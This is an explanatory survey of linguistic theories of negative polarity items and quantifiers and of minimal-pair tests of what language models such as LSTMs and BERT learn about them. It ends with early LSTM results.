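# Negative polarity items and quantifiers as tests of what language models know about meaning

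## Polarity items, quantifiers and how language models are tested

Negative polarity items (NPIs) are words and phrases, such as "any", "ever" and "at all", that speakers accept only in certain contexts, most of them negative. Quantifiers are expressions, such as "every", "few" and "at most six", that indicate how many things, or what share of them, a statement is true of. Linguists have long studied both because their use involves grammar as well as meaning. More recently, researchers have used them to test whether language models, the programs behind chatbots, have learned anything about meaning beyond which words tend to occur together.

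Warstadt, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating BERT's Knowledge of Language*, introduce NPIs with three sentences. An asterisk marks a sentence that speakers reject.

- Mary hasn't eaten any cookies.
- \*Mary has eaten any cookies.
- \*Any cookies haven't been eaten.

"Mary has eaten any cookies" is unacceptable because nothing in it permits "any". In "Mary hasn't eaten any cookies", the negation permits "any", and linguists call it the licensor. Speakers also reject "Any cookies haven't been eaten", even though it contains a negation, because "any" lies outside the negation's scope, the part of the sentence over which the negation takes effect. A speaker therefore has to keep track of the NPI, the licensor and the licensor's scope. Other licensors of "any" include "only", "if", "rarely" and questions, and the extent of the scope differs among them.

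Going by these sentences alone, one might think that the negation simply has to come before the NPI. Everaert, Huybregts and colleagues, in *Structures, Not Strings* (2015), give a pair that rules this out. "The book I bought did not appeal to anybody" is fine, and "\*The book I did not buy appealed to anybody" is not, although "not" precedes "anybody" in both. Japanese shows the same thing from the other side, since *nani-mo* ("anything") comes before the negative part of the verb and the sentence is still good. What matters is the position of the negation in the sentence's tree of phrases. Here is a simplified tree for the good English sentence, where S is the whole sentence, NP the noun phrase that serves as its subject, and VP the verb phrase:

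```
                    S
          __________|__________
         |                     |
         NP                    VP
 the book I bought       ______|______
                        |             |
                     did not  appeal to anybody
```

A node dominates everything below it. Node A c-commands node B if neither dominates the other and every node that dominates A also dominates B. The nodes above "did not" are VP and S, and both also dominate "anybody", so the negation c-commands the NPI. In the bad sentence, "not" is inside the subject, "the book I did not buy". The subject's NP node dominates "not" but not "anybody", so "not" does not c-command "anybody". The same reasoning applies to "Any cookies haven't been eaten", where the negation is inside the verb phrase and the subject is outside it.

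C-command is a first approximation to scope. Linguists also use it for several other dependencies, such as that between a pronoun and the phrase it refers back to, and Bruening (2026) describes environments in which these dependencies imply conflicting trees for the same sentence. The approximation is good enough for the sentences in most tests of language models.

### Quantifiers as relations between sets

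In "every student left", the quantifier "every" relates the set of students to the set of individuals who left. Linguists call the noun "student" the restrictor and the predicate "left" the nuclear scope. A stands for the restrictor's set, B for the nuclear scope's set, and #(X) for the number of members of X. The table's definitions of "every", "some", "no" and "most" come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Quantifiers* (2005), which lists "every" as "all". "Few" has no fixed cut-off. A common treatment lets context supply a threshold, and the example assumes one third.

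Suppose there are five students. On Monday three of them leave, and so does a teacher. On Tuesday one student leaves.

| Quantifier | "… student(s) left" is true when | Monday (3 of 5) | Tuesday (1 of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| every | A ⊆ B: all of A is inside B | false | false |
| some | A ∩ B ≠ ∅: A and B overlap | true | true |
| no | A ∩ B = ∅: A and B do not overlap | false | false |
| few | #(A ∩ B) / #(A) is below the threshold | false (3/5) | true (1/5) |
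| most | #(A ∩ B) > #(A − B) | true (3 > 2) | false (1 < 4) |

The teacher makes no difference to any row. As far as anyone knows, only the members of B that are also in A count for natural-language determiners in general, so "most students smoke" means the same as "most students are students who smoke".

The definitions determine which sentences entail which others. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation in which the first is true. "I have been to Paris" entails "I have been to France". Negation reverses the direction, so "I haven't been to France" entails "I haven't been to Paris" (an example from Warstadt and colleagues). "No" also reverses it, while "some" does not. The NPI "ever" is likewise acceptable with "no", as in "No one will ever succeed", but not with "some", as in "\*Someone will ever succeed". Linguists disagree about whether this reversal is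 the actual rule for NPIs.

The reversal results from composition. A sentence's meaning depends on the meanings of its parts and how they combine, so moving "not" from one clause to another can change what the sentence entails and where an NPI may appear.

Some of what a listener takes from a sentence is presupposed, meaning that the speaker takes it for granted and does not assert it. "Both students left" presupposes that there are exactly two students. The question "Did both students leave?" has the same presupposition, though it asserts nothing. A similar issue arises even with "every". Under the set definition, "every student left" is true if there are no students, which sounds odd. Aristotle held that such a sentence entails that there are students.

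A scalar implicature is the inference that a stronger word doesn't apply because the speaker chose a weaker one. For example, a listener who hears "some students left" usually concludes that not all of them did. The set definition of "some" doesn't include this inference, and a speaker can withdraw it without contradiction by saying "Some students left, in fact all of them did." The inference belongs to pragmatics, the study of what people infer from a speaker's choice of words beyond their literal meaning. A model could learn the set relation for "some" without the implicature, or learn the implicature from typical usage without the set relation.

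### What a language model computes

A language model defines a probability distribution over sequences of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *RNNs and LSTMs*, illustrate the usual way of doing this with the words "Thanks for all the". The model computes, for every word in its vocabulary, how probable that word is as the next one, "fish" among them. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the probability of a whole sentence:

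P(w₁ … w_N) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(w_N | w₁ … w_N−1)

In practice the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Researchers studying NPIs and quantifiers use three kinds of model, which differ in what parts of a sentence can influence a prediction.

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent network, which processes a sentence one word at a time and carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. In the simplest recurrent network the new hidden state is

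h_t = g(U h_t−1 + W e_t)

where e_t is the vector for the current word, h_t−1 is the previous hidden state, U and W are matrices of learned weights, and g is a nonlinear function. An LSTM adds gates, which regulate how much old information the network keeps. All the network's information about earlier words has to pass through this bottleneck. Take a test sentence from Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*: "No authors that the security guards like have ever been famous." Seven words stand between "no" and "ever", and if the updates for those seven words erase the trace of "no", the LSTM has nothing left from which to predict "ever".

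Left-to-right transformers, such as the GPT and Llama families, also predict each word from the words before it. But their attention mechanism draws directly on the representations of all the earlier words, so they can still use "no" when they reach "ever", however many words come between them.

BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, is a masked language model. According to Jurafsky and Martin's *Masked Language Models* (2026), its training procedure picks 15% of the tokens, replaces most of them with a mask marker (and a few with random words), and trains the network to recover the originals from the words on both sides. When a mask precedes "students have ever lived here", the word "ever" can help BERT decide between "No" and "Most". An LSTM or a left-to-right transformer has to assign probabilities to those two words before it reaches "ever". Because BERT uses the words on both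 sides, the multiplication above does not apply to it. Researchers instead compare the probabilities of two candidate words at the mask, or mask each word in turn and add up the log probabilities.

### Scoring a minimal pair

The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability in context, −log₂ P(w | context). It is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2, and each extra bit means the word is half as probable. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the surprisals of the words add up to the surprisal of the sentence. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal per word. A perplexity of 32 corresponds to choosing among 32 equally likely words at every step.

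Developers have long compared models by their perplexity on unseen text. Marvin and Linzen explain that perplexity reveals little about grammar because most sentences are simple and most words are predictable from their neighbours, so a model can reach a low perplexity just by learning common word combinations. They cite a comparison by Tran and colleagues in which the model with slightly better perplexity made three times as many errors on difficult subject-verb agreement.

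Their alternative is the minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one respect, one acceptable and one not. The model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. The example below shows the scoring for one of their pairs, with invented surprisals in bits.

| Word | "No students have ever lived here" | "\*Most students have ever lived here" |
|---|---|---|
| No / Most | 6 | 7 |
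| students | 8 | 5 |
| have | 3 | 2 |
| ever | 4 | 12 |
| lived | 6 | 6 |
| here | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 30 | 35 |
| Perplexity | 32 | about 57 |

The acceptable sentence totals 5 bits fewer than the bad one, which makes it 32 times as probable, so the model passes. Almost all of the evidence comes from "ever", whose probability is 1 in 16 after "No students have" and 1 in 4,096 after "Most students have". Before that word, the bad sentence was more probable, at 14 bits against 17, because "most students" is the likelier opening in this example. If "ever" added only 6 bits after "Most students have", the bad sentence would total 29 bits, 1 fewer than the acceptable sentence, and the model would fail. Yet "ever" would still be only a quarter as likely there as after "No students have". Scoring whole sentences and scoring only the critical word can therefore give opposite results for the same model.

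Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, put this problem into a formula. They treat a sentence s as the expression of some message m, which the speaker puts into words either correctly (g = 1) or with an error (g = 0), and sum over the possibilities:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

A grammatical sentence with an unusual message can thus be less probable than an ungrammatical one with a common message. GPT-2, an early left-to-right transformer, assigned "The moons emerge" a lower probability than "\*The moon emerge", presumably because people seldom write about more than one moon. If both sentences in a pair carry the same message, the message's probability, P(m), cancels out of the comparison, leaving the grammatical error to account for the difference.

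Leivada and colleagues object that people can judge a sentence without comparing it to another, so a model that needs the comparison differs from people. They think a probability threshold should separate good sentences from bad. Hu and colleagues reply that we shouldn't expect such a threshold, because different sentences convey different messages. When they pooled unrelated sentences, they found that probability only weakly separated the good from the bad. They also think that asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical doesn't solve the problem, because the answer also depends on whether the model has learned what "grammatical" means.

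The reply is convincing for agreement errors, where "the author laughs" and "\*the author laugh" express the same thing. It is less convincing for NPIs, because swapping the licensor changes the meaning as well as the grammar. "\*Most students have ever lived here" looks like a slip for "Most students have lived here", which means nearly the opposite of "No students have ever lived here". Pairs that keep the negation but move it, like the two sentences about the book, reduce the problem but don't remove it, because moving the negation changes which book the sentence is about.

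### Why polarity items and quantifiers

This dependence on meaning also makes NPIs attractive as a test. A misplaced "ever" sounds ungrammatical, just as "the author laugh" does, so researchers can measure both errors with the model's probabilities, without asking it any questions. But English agreement mostly shows in the form of the words, often in a final "-s", while "no", "few", "rarely", "if" and "at most six" share no ending or part of speech. If the expressions that license "ever" have anything in common, it is something in their meaning, and linguists have not yet agreed on a single property that covers every case.

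"Ever" often follows "no", "never" and "if" in ordinary text, so a model could still pass many pairs by storing those associations, without representing scope or entailment. To check for this, researchers put a negative word where it cannot license the NPI, or use licensors too rare for the model to have stored. With quantifiers, they can also test meaning directly by checking whether a model's predictions after "few students" differ from those after "most students" in the way the set definitions require.

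## What linguistic theory says governs polarity items and quantifiers

### Downward entailment

Gilles Fauconnier (1975) and William Ladusaw (1979) proposed the best-known answer to what "no", "few" and "doubt" have in common, and they built it on the reversal of entailment under negation. Take a sentence with a gap in it and treat it as a function F, which yields a statement for whatever fills the gap. F is downward-entailing if

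for all X and Y such that X ⊆ Y: F(Y) entails F(X)

A context F is downward-entailing if F(Y) entails F(X) whenever X is more specific than Y, as "cod" is more specific than "fish". It is upward-entailing if F(X) entails F(Y) instead, and non-monotonic if neither holds. The gap in "Ann didn't eat ___" is downward-entailing, since "Ann didn't eat fish" entails "Ann didn't eat cod". Ladusaw's hypothesis is that an NPI is acceptable only in the scope of an expression that creates a downward-entailing context. According to Gajewski (2011), in *Licensing strong NPIs*, nobody before Ladusaw had convincingly described which expressions license "any" and "ever".

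A quantifier takes two arguments, the restrictor and the nuclear scope, which can behave differently. Replacing "student" with "tall student" tests the restrictor, and replacing "left" with "left early" tests the nuclear scope.

| Quantifier | Restrictor | Example | Nuclear scope | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| every | downward | Every student with any sense left | upward | \*Every student ever left |
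| some | upward | \*Some students with any sense left | upward | \*Some students ever left |
| no | downward | No student with any sense left | downward | No student ever left |
| few | downward if "few" means a small number, non-monotonic if it means a small share | Few students with any sense left | downward | Few students ever left |

The account's most impressive result is its explanation of "every." "Every student left" entails "every tall student left" but not "every student left early." "Every" therefore licenses an NPI in its first argument, the noun phrase, but not in its second, the verb phrase. A list of negative-sounding words would not predict this difference.

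The restrictor of "few" is less clear-cut, because whether "Few students left" implies "Few tall students left" depends on what "few" means. The inference holds if "few" means fewer than some fixed number, but it can fail if "few" means less than a third. On the Tuesday when one of the five students left, "Few students left" is true on this second reading. But if exactly two of the five are tall and the one who left is among them, half of the tall students left, so "Few tall students left" is false.

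"Most" has the same problem, and it has no second reading that would help. If three of five students left and the two who stayed are the only tall ones, "Most students left" is true but "Most tall students left" is false. Yet Barker (2017) points out in *Negative Polarity as Scope Marking* that "Most students with any amount of money left" is acceptable. Questions raise a different problem. "Did Ann see anyone?" is acceptable, but a question is neither true nor false, so it has no entailments in the ordinary sense. "Only Bill ate anything" is also acceptable, although "Only Bill ate a vegetable" doesn't entail "Only Bill ate kale", since Bill may have eaten nothing but carrots.

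### Presupposition and "only"

Kai von Fintel (1999) revised the definition of downward entailment to handle "only", and the revision also covers "sorry", "surprising" and "if". It uses the philosopher P. F. Strawson's idea of taking for granted whatever the conclusion presupposes when testing an inference. F is Strawson-downward-entailing if, for all X ⊆ Y such that the presuppositions of F(X) hold, F(Y) entails F(X).

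1. "Only Bill ate a vegetable" presupposes that Bill ate a vegetable. It asserts that nobody other than Bill did.
2. The assertion is downward-entailing by itself. If nobody other than Bill ate a vegetable, nobody other than Bill ate kale.
3. The presupposition is not. Bill's having eaten a vegetable doesn't guarantee that he ate kale, and this is the only reason the ordinary inference fails.
4. "Only Bill ate kale" presupposes that Bill ate kale, so the test adds this as a premise. "Only Bill ate a vegetable" and "Bill ate kale" together do entail "Only Bill ate kale".

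The same test correctly excludes "also". "Also Mary read a book" presupposes that someone other than Mary read a book and asserts that Mary did. Even if we grant that someone else read a thousand-year-old book, we can't infer from this sentence that Mary read one, so "\*Also Mary read any book" is bad.

Whether "only" passes the test depends on what it presupposes, which is not settled. Crnič (2018), in *Topics in Semantics*, compares two candidates: that the person named did the thing, or merely that somebody did. On the second view, "Only John and Bill read a book" presupposes just that somebody read a book, and asserts both that John and Bill did and that nobody else did. Even if somebody read a long book, it might have been John alone, so "Only John and Bill read a long book" doesn't follow, and "only" no longer passes the test.

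Even when we assume the presuppositions hold, the condition is too strict for some sentences. Barker's example is "I bought the cheapest laptop with any reviews". The cheapest laptop with reviews may have only bad ones, so buying it doesn't entail buying the cheapest laptop with *positive* reviews, even though both laptops exist and every presupposition is satisfied.

The condition is also too loose, because it allows the unacceptable "\*John talked to the girl who read any book." "The girl who read a book" presupposes that exactly one girl did. If we also grant that exactly one girl read a long book, she must be the same girl. Whatever is true of her under one description is then true under the other, so the inference holds in both directions. Crnič therefore requires that the context be Strawson-downward-entailing and not also Strawson-upward-entailing. The revised condition also rules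 out Manfred Krifka's "\*Zero or more students read anything." That sentence is true whatever replaces "anything," so inferences trivially hold in both directions.

### Rival accounts

Anastasia Giannakidou's theory doesn't rely on entailment between sets. She calls a context F veridical if F(p) entails p, and hypothesizes that NPIs appear only in nonveridical contexts. Questions are a problem for the entailment account, but her hypothesis correctly allows NPIs in them, because asking whether Ann saw Bill doesn't entail that she saw him. It also allows "Ann doubts that Bill ever ate any fish". To cover quantifiers, Giannakidou extends the definition to existence. "Every student who ate any fish left" is allowed because it doesn't guarantee that any student ate fish. But "Only Ann saw anything" and "Exactly two robots saw anything" both entail that somebody saw something, and Barker treats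 them as counterexamples. Nonveridicality also isn't enough for English "ever". "Hope" is nonveridical, since people hope for things that turn out false, yet "\*Ann hopes Bill ever left" is bad.

None of this explains why a word should be restricted to such contexts. Nirit Kadmon and Fred Landman (1993) proposed that "any" widens the set of things under discussion, so that "any potatoes" includes borderline potatoes that "potatoes" might leave out. Widening makes a denial stronger ("I don't have ANY potatoes") and a positive statement weaker. They require widening to strengthen the sentence, so the restriction of "any" to downward-entailing contexts follows from the word's purpose. Krifka (1995) objected that "This sequence doesn't have any prime numbers in it" is acceptable even though there are no borderline primes to include.

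Krifka kept the idea of strength but replaced widening with a comparison. "Anyone" evokes narrower alternatives, such as "a tall person" and "a short person", and a speaker who asserts a sentence implies that the stronger alternatives are false. In "\*Ann saw anyone" every alternative is stronger, because seeing a tall person entails seeing a person. The sentence therefore means that Ann saw somebody but nobody tall, nobody who isn't tall, and so on for every property, which is a contradiction. Under negation no alternative is stronger than the sentence itself, so the speaker doesn't imply that any of them is false. Gennaro Chierchia (2013) builds the comparison into grammar as a silent operator that means roughly "only". Barker worries that this blurs the line between what a sentence says and what a speaker means by it.

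Chierchia's approach works best for sentences where something comes between a licensor and an NPI. "Bill didn't give Mary anything" is good, but "\*Bill didn't give everyone anything" is bad, even though the negation still reverses entailment. As Gajewski sets out Chierchia's explanation, "Bill didn't give everyone something" is weaker than "Bill didn't give anyone something", so a listener infers that the stronger sentence is false and that Bill did give someone something. When this implicature is added to the literal meaning, the downward inference fails, because giving someone something doesn't entail giving someone a book. Speakers can normally cancel an implicature, yet many of these sentences stay bad in every context. Chierchia answers that grammar computes the implicature even if the context later overrides it.

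Marcia Linebarger (1980, 1987) used implicature for a different purpose. In her theory, an NPI is acceptable if it is directly under negation, either in the sentence itself or in a further negative statement that the sentence conveys. Her best evidence is "exactly", which is non-monotonic. "Exactly 4 people have ever read my dissertation" is acceptable because the speaker's point is that hardly anyone has read it. If the number is 4,000, "ever" sounds odd. Barker adds that a large number sounds better if it is smaller than expected, as in a remark that in fifteen years exactly 712 economics majors have ever taken any courses at the business school. But almost any sentence implies something negative. "Bill almost read a book" implies that he didn't read one, yet "\*Bill almost read any book" is unacceptable, so the theory needs further conditions on which implications count.

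Barker's own proposal starts from ambiguity. "If a relative of mine dies, I'll inherit a fortune" can be about one particular relative (the indefinite takes wide scope, over "if") or about any relative at all (narrow scope). Replace "a relative" with "any relative" and only the narrow reading is left. Barker suggests that NPIs exist partly to mark narrow scope, and that they can appear only where marking it is useful:

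an NPI is acceptable only if the wide-scope reading does not entail the narrow-scope reading

"Every woman read a book" fails this condition, because if there is one book that every woman read, then every woman read a book. "Ann didn't eat fish" meets it, because if there is some fish that Ann didn't eat, it doesn't follow that she ate none. The condition also gives the right result for "most": if most students who had a certain amount of money departed, it doesn't follow that most students who had any money did. But the condition also allows some unacceptable sentences. It holds for "\*Between 5 and 10 students ever said anything", which Gajewski lists as unacceptable, because there can be one thing that six students said while thirty students said something or other. Barker presents the condition only as a necessary one, to be combined with a requirement about the point of the utterance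 like the one that "exactly" calls for, and thinks several such factors probably operate together.

### Weak and strong items

Some NPIs can appear in fewer contexts than "any" and "ever". Frans Zwarts (1998) sorted NPIs by the logical strength of the licensor they need.

| Class of NPI | Property of the licensor F | Example of a licensor |
|---|---|---|
| weak ("any", "ever") | downward-entailing | at most 5 doctors |
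| strong ("in weeks", "until his birthday") | anti-additive: F(X or Y) ⇔ F(X) and F(Y) | no doctor |
| superstrong | antimorphic: anti-additive, and also F(X and Y) ⇔ F(X) or F(Y) | not |

"No student smokes or drinks" is equivalent to "No student smokes and no student drinks", so "no" is anti-additive. "Few" is not anti-additive. Suppose "few" means "at most a third". If two students in ten smoke and two others drink, then few smoke and few drink, but four in ten smoke or drink, which is too many to be few. The polarity item "in weeks" is acceptable with "no", as in "No doctor has seen Mary in weeks", but not with "at most 5", which isn't anti-additive either, as in "\*At most 5 doctors have seen Mary in weeks". "No" fails the test for the superstrong class because it can be true that no student both smokes and drinks while some smoke and others drink.

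Some licensors don't fit this classification. "Few" can license a strong item, as in a line Gajewski quotes from one of Sue Grafton's detective novels, "one of the few dogs I'd met in years that I really liked". "Only" counts as anti-additive once its presuppositions are taken for granted, but it doesn't license strong NPIs. Gajewski's solution drops the requirement of anti-additivity. Both classes need a downward-entailing context, but the licensor's presuppositions and implicatures count as part of its meaning only for strong items. "Few students smoke" suggests that some do, and "some smoke" doesn't entail that some smoke Camels. The full meaning of "few" is therefore not downward-entailing, while "no" has no such implicature. Since implicatures vary with context, this account also leaves room for the disagreement among speakers about "few".

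### People's inferences and their judgments of NPIs

If the entailment account is right, the people who accept a downward inference in some context should be the ones who accept an NPI there. Emmanuel Chemla, Vincent Homer and Daniel Rothschild (2011) tested this in two groups of 24 French speakers. Chemla (2014) describes the procedure in *Logic in Grammar*. The sentences were about aliens who had come to Earth, so that participants couldn't rely on world knowledge. In one block, participants rated how natural sentences sounded with the French NPI *le moindre* ("the slightest"). In another, they rated how well one sentence followed from another, in both directions. For example, one pair was "Each alien who has tasted salmon is hairy" and the same claim about smoked salmon. Each group saw seven or eight contexts, and each person judged about 250 items.

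The degree to which participants judged a context to be downward-entailing accounted for 28% of the variation in their NPI ratings on average, and the degree to which they judged it not to be upward-entailing accounted for 23%. Together, the two accounted for 45%. This supports adding a ban on NPIs in upward-entailing contexts, which Crnič did on quite different grounds. Participants' own inferences also predicted their NPI ratings better than other participants' inferences did, though only in somewhat more than 59% of comparisons, against 50% by chance. NPI acceptability therefore seems to depend on perceived rather than logical entailment. Chemla and colleagues use this to defend the account against the counterexample of "most", arguing that people accept NPIs in its restrictor because they tend to accept the invalid downward inference there.

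An NPI might also affect the inferences people draw. Szabolcsi, Bott and McElree, in *The effect of negative polarity items on inference verification*, found no evidence that an NPI makes downward inferences easier. Denić, Homer and colleagues (2021), in *The influence of polarity items on inferential judgments*, suspected that those inferences had been too easy to leave room for improvement. Their four online experiments, with 293 English speakers after exclusions, included non-monotonic sentences such as "Exactly 12 aliens saw (any) birds". Participants filled in a bar to show how strongly they would conclude, for example, that exactly 12 aliens saw doves.

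Neither the upward nor the downward inference is valid with "exactly 12" or "only 12". Without an NPI, participants gave the upward inference 45.4% on average and the downward one 27.8%. With "any" in the sentence, they gave 39.7% and 29.2%. All four experiments produced a shift in this direction, but it is small and comes mostly from participants rejecting the upward inference more firmly.

Denić and colleagues also tested sentences with two reversals, such as "Every alien who did not see any doves is hairy". The reversals cancel out, so the sentence as a whole is upward-entailing. Most theorists say "any" is acceptable here because the smaller phrase "did not see any doves" is downward-entailing. Participants were not very confident that the whole sentence was upward-entailing. They gave the valid inference 54.9% and the invalid one 41.4%, compared with about 90% and 30% for simple upward-entailing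 sentences in the first experiment. "Any" seemed to make their judgments less accurate, though the evidence for this is weaker. Perhaps people accept "any" in such sentences partly because they misjudge what the whole sentence entails.

These results favour theories in which a listener checks whether the NPI strengthens the sentence. Theories based on nonveridicality, scope or syntax don't by themselves predict that adding "any" would change an inference. But someone who had only noticed that "any" usually appears in negative sentences might also treat an unclear sentence as more negative when it contains "any", which could explain the results without such a check.

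### Two restrictions on quantifiers

"There is a student in the garden" is acceptable, but "\*There is every student in the garden" is not. Gary Milsark observed in the 1970s that "a", "some", "no", "few" and "three" can follow "there is" or "there are", while "every", "each", "both" and "most" can't.

Jon Barwise and Robin Cooper (1981) derived the restriction from the set definitions. They took "There are Q students" to mean that Q students exist, so the nuclear scope B is E, the set of everything that exists. For "some", the condition A ∩ B ≠ ∅ becomes A ∩ E ≠ ∅, which is informative because it is true if there are students and false if there aren't. For "every", A ⊆ B becomes A ⊆ E, which is true of any set. "There are both students" is also uninformative, because it presupposes that the two students exist. On this view, speakers reject the sentences with "every" and "both" because they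 can't be informative.

The derivation works for "most" only if "most" presupposes that there are students, because #(A ∩ E) > #(A − E) reduces to #(A) > 0, which just means that there are students. A more general objection is that uninformative sentences, such as "Every student is a student", don't usually sound ungrammatical to people.

One alternative relies on presupposition alone. A "there is" sentence is meant to introduce something, and a quantifier that presupposes that there are students defeats that purpose. This explanation is natural for "both", but for "every" it requires "every student" to presuppose that there are students, which the plain set definition doesn't include. Another proposal appeals to symmetry. "Some students smoke" is equivalent to "Some smokers are students", but "Every student smokes" is not equivalent to "Every smoker is a student", because the truth of an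 "every" sentence depends on the students who don't smoke as well as on those who do. Chemla and Rothschild compared the two properties in a preliminary study of 13 quantifiers. Ratings of "there is" sentences correlated with people's judgments of symmetry (r² = 0.32), slightly better with two measures of presupposition (0.38 and 0.41), and best with symmetry and presupposition combined.

The other restriction is on "at least" and "at most". In arithmetic, "at least three" and "more than two" are the same for whole numbers. Geurts and Nouwen (2007), in *At Least et al*, showed that in English they are not. "Betty didn't have more than two martinis" is fine, and "?Betty didn't have at least three martinis" is odd. "Few of the girls had at most three martinis" is odd too. Geurts and Nouwen propose that "at least" and "at most" contain a statement about what is certain or possible:

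- "More than three girls danced" means just that the number of dancing girls is above three.
- "At least four girls danced" means that it is certain that four girls danced and possible that more did.
- "At most four girls danced" means that it is possible that four girls danced and not possible that more did.

This gives a natural reason for the oddness under negation, since other expressions of a speaker's uncertainty, such as "perhaps", also sound odd under negation ("\*Betty didn't perhaps have a martini"). It also explains why someone who knows that Beryl had exactly three sherries would hesitate to conclude that she had at least three.

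Other accounts explain the speaker's uncertainty without making it part of the phrases' lexical meaning. In a pragmatic account, "at least four" means four or more, and a listener infers that the speaker doesn't know the exact number because the speaker mentions four but leaves higher numbers open. Yabushita, in *Partition Semantics of At Least & At Most*, attributes the effects to interaction with modal expressions elsewhere in the sentence, spoken or silent. Cohen and Krifka (2011), in *Superlative Quantifiers as Modifiers of Meta-Speech Acts*, argue that "at least" and "at most" modify the act of asserting rather than the content asserted.

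In the first experiment of *Superlative-modified numerals and negation* (Mihoc and Davidson, 2020), 96 people saw card players make statements about their hands and judged whether the other players would understand. For "I don't have ___ three diamonds", the odds of a "yes" were about 10 times higher with "more than" than with "at least", and about 41 times higher with "less than" than with "at most". In "If you have ___ three diamonds, then we have something in common", "at least" and "more than" did not differ reliably. So the difficulty comes from negation in particular, not from downward entailment in general.

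A second experiment, with 40 people, changed the ending of the conditional. "If you have at most three diamonds, you win" was easier to accept than the version ending in "you lose", with odds about 33 times higher. "If you don't have at least three diamonds" was easier to accept with "you lose". None of the accounts that Mihoc and Davidson considered predicts the whole pattern. Benchmark designers have made minimal pairs out of both quantifier restrictions, but the second is a less reliable basis for a right answer, because "Betty didn't have at least three martinis" is clumsy but intelligible, and it becomes fine as a correction ("she had at least FIVE").

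### What a learner has to work out from text

If some version of the entailment account is right, a learner who has only text has to group "no", "doubt", "if" and "at most 5" by their effect on inference, and has to assign that effect to one argument of "every" but not the other. This is difficult because a sentence like "No student ever left" seldom appears next to a sentence it entails.

Some of the informative sentences are also rare. In *Negative Polarity Items in the Restrictor of a Determiner*, Holland, Khalil and colleagues searched the British National Corpus and a large web corpus for NPIs in restrictors. They found four examples with upward-entailing quantifiers and none with downward-entailing ones, where everyone agrees that NPIs are acceptable, so the query probably missed many examples. Rare licensors and rare NPIs make the problem worse, since a learner may see each of them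 many times but hardly ever see them together.

English "any" can also appear without negation, as in "Any student can solve this" and "Take any card", where it means roughly "whichever you like". Linguists call this the free-choice use. Chierchia's *Broaden Your Views* cites a survey by Martin Haspelmath of about 150 languages, roughly half of which use the same forms for free-choice and negative polarity items. Learners of those languages hear the word in many positive sentences but still have to conclude that sentences like "\*Mary has eaten any cookies" are bad.

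Ordinary text also doesn't mark ungrammatical sentences with asterisks, as linguists do. If "most students have ever" never appears, it may be ungrammatical or just uncommon, like many grammatical sentences that nobody has written. A language model does get indirect evidence, because training lowers the probability it assigns to "ever" after "most students have" whenever a different word follows. But training does the same to any rare continuation, whether or not it is grammatical.

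Stored associations may be enough for many sentences, however. A handful of licensors, among them "not", "no", "if", "without" and the question form, could account for most of the NPIs in ordinary text. In the syntactic theories that Denić and colleagues describe, licensing is a dependency between an NPI and certain operators, much like agreement between subject and verb, and speakers don't have to check any entailments. On this view, a learner with a list of licensors and a grasp of sentence structure would know most of what there is to know about licensing. The list would have to distinguish the two arguments of "every", which is feasible. It is harder to see what entry for "exactly" would allow "ever" when exactly four people have read a dissertation but rule it out when exactly four thousand have.

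## First tests of LSTM language models: constructed and natural sentences

In 2018 two pairs of researchers tested whether an LSTM had learned where NPIs can appear, with apparently opposite results. Marvin and Linzen found that their LSTM preferred the unacceptable sentence more often than the acceptable one. Jumelet and Hupkes (2018), in *Do Language Models Understand Anything?*, found that theirs strongly preferred "any" under a negation. The networks were practically the same, each with two layers of 650 units and trained on English Wikipedia. Jumelet and Hupkes used a network released by Kristina Gulordava and colleagues, and Marvin and Linzen used that group's training text and settings, so most of the disagreement must come from the tests.

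### Constructed pairs

Marvin and Linzen wrote templates and filled the slots with every combination of words from a short list. This gave them about 350,000 pairs, most of which concern subject-verb agreement or reflexive pronouns such as "himself". The NPI pairs all use "ever" and plural nouns. In 792 simple pairs, the first word determines whether the sentence is good, so "No authors have ever been popular" is good and "\*Most authors have ever been popular" is bad.

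The other 31,680 pairs have a relative clause, and both sentences contain "no". "No authors that the chefs like have ever been popular" is good. "\*The authors that no chefs like have ever been popular" is bad, because "no" doesn't c-command "ever". A model that has learned only that "ever" tends to follow a negative word can't use "ever" to distinguish the good sentence from the bad one.

They trained three models on the same 90 million words. The first, a 5-gram model, predicts each word from the previous four by counting sequences in the training text, and uses shorter sequences when it hasn't seen the longer one. The second was the LSTM, and the third was an LSTM that also learned to predict each word's supertag, a detailed label for how the word combines with its neighbours. A transitive verb's supertag, for instance, indicates that the verb needs a subject on its left and an object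 on its right.

For comparison, 100 people recruited online saw the two sentences of a pair together and picked the more acceptable one. Marvin and Linzen excluded 16 of them for making more than one mistake on ten easy agreement pairs. The table shows how often each model and the remaining participants preferred the good sentence, where guessing would give 50%.

| NPI pairs | 5-gram | LSTM | LSTM with supertags | People |
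|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 6% | 40% | 48% | 98% |
| With a relative clause | 60% | 41% | 73% | 81% |

A model with no information about NPIs should be right about half the time, but the 5-gram model was right only 6% of the time, so something in these pairs must favour the bad sentence. This bias may also explain the LSTM's 40%, which otherwise looks like a failure to learn about NPIs, especially as the same network got 94% on simple agreement ("The author laughs").

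Marvin and Linzen think the frequency of the opening words explains the 5-gram model's scores. The model can in principle connect "no" with "ever" three words later, but it seems to have fallen back on comparing two-word sequences, and "most students" is presumably more common than "no students". In the relative-clause pairs, frequency also helps the good sentence, because "that the" and "the chef" are more common than "that no" and "no chef". This is enough to outweigh the good sentence's rarer opening. The 5-gram model therefore scored 60% on these harder pairs, even though it had no way of connecting "no" to "ever" in them.

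The same frequencies affect the LSTM. When Marvin and Linzen plotted its log probability for each word of the simple pairs, it did seem to distinguish the good sentence from the bad one at "ever". But the difference was too small to offset the higher probability it had already given the bad sentence for "most". The LSTM's accuracy also varied with tense, which has nothing to do with licensing. In the simple pairs it was 35% with "have ever been" and 45% with "will ever be", and in the relative-clause pairs it was 37% and 44%.

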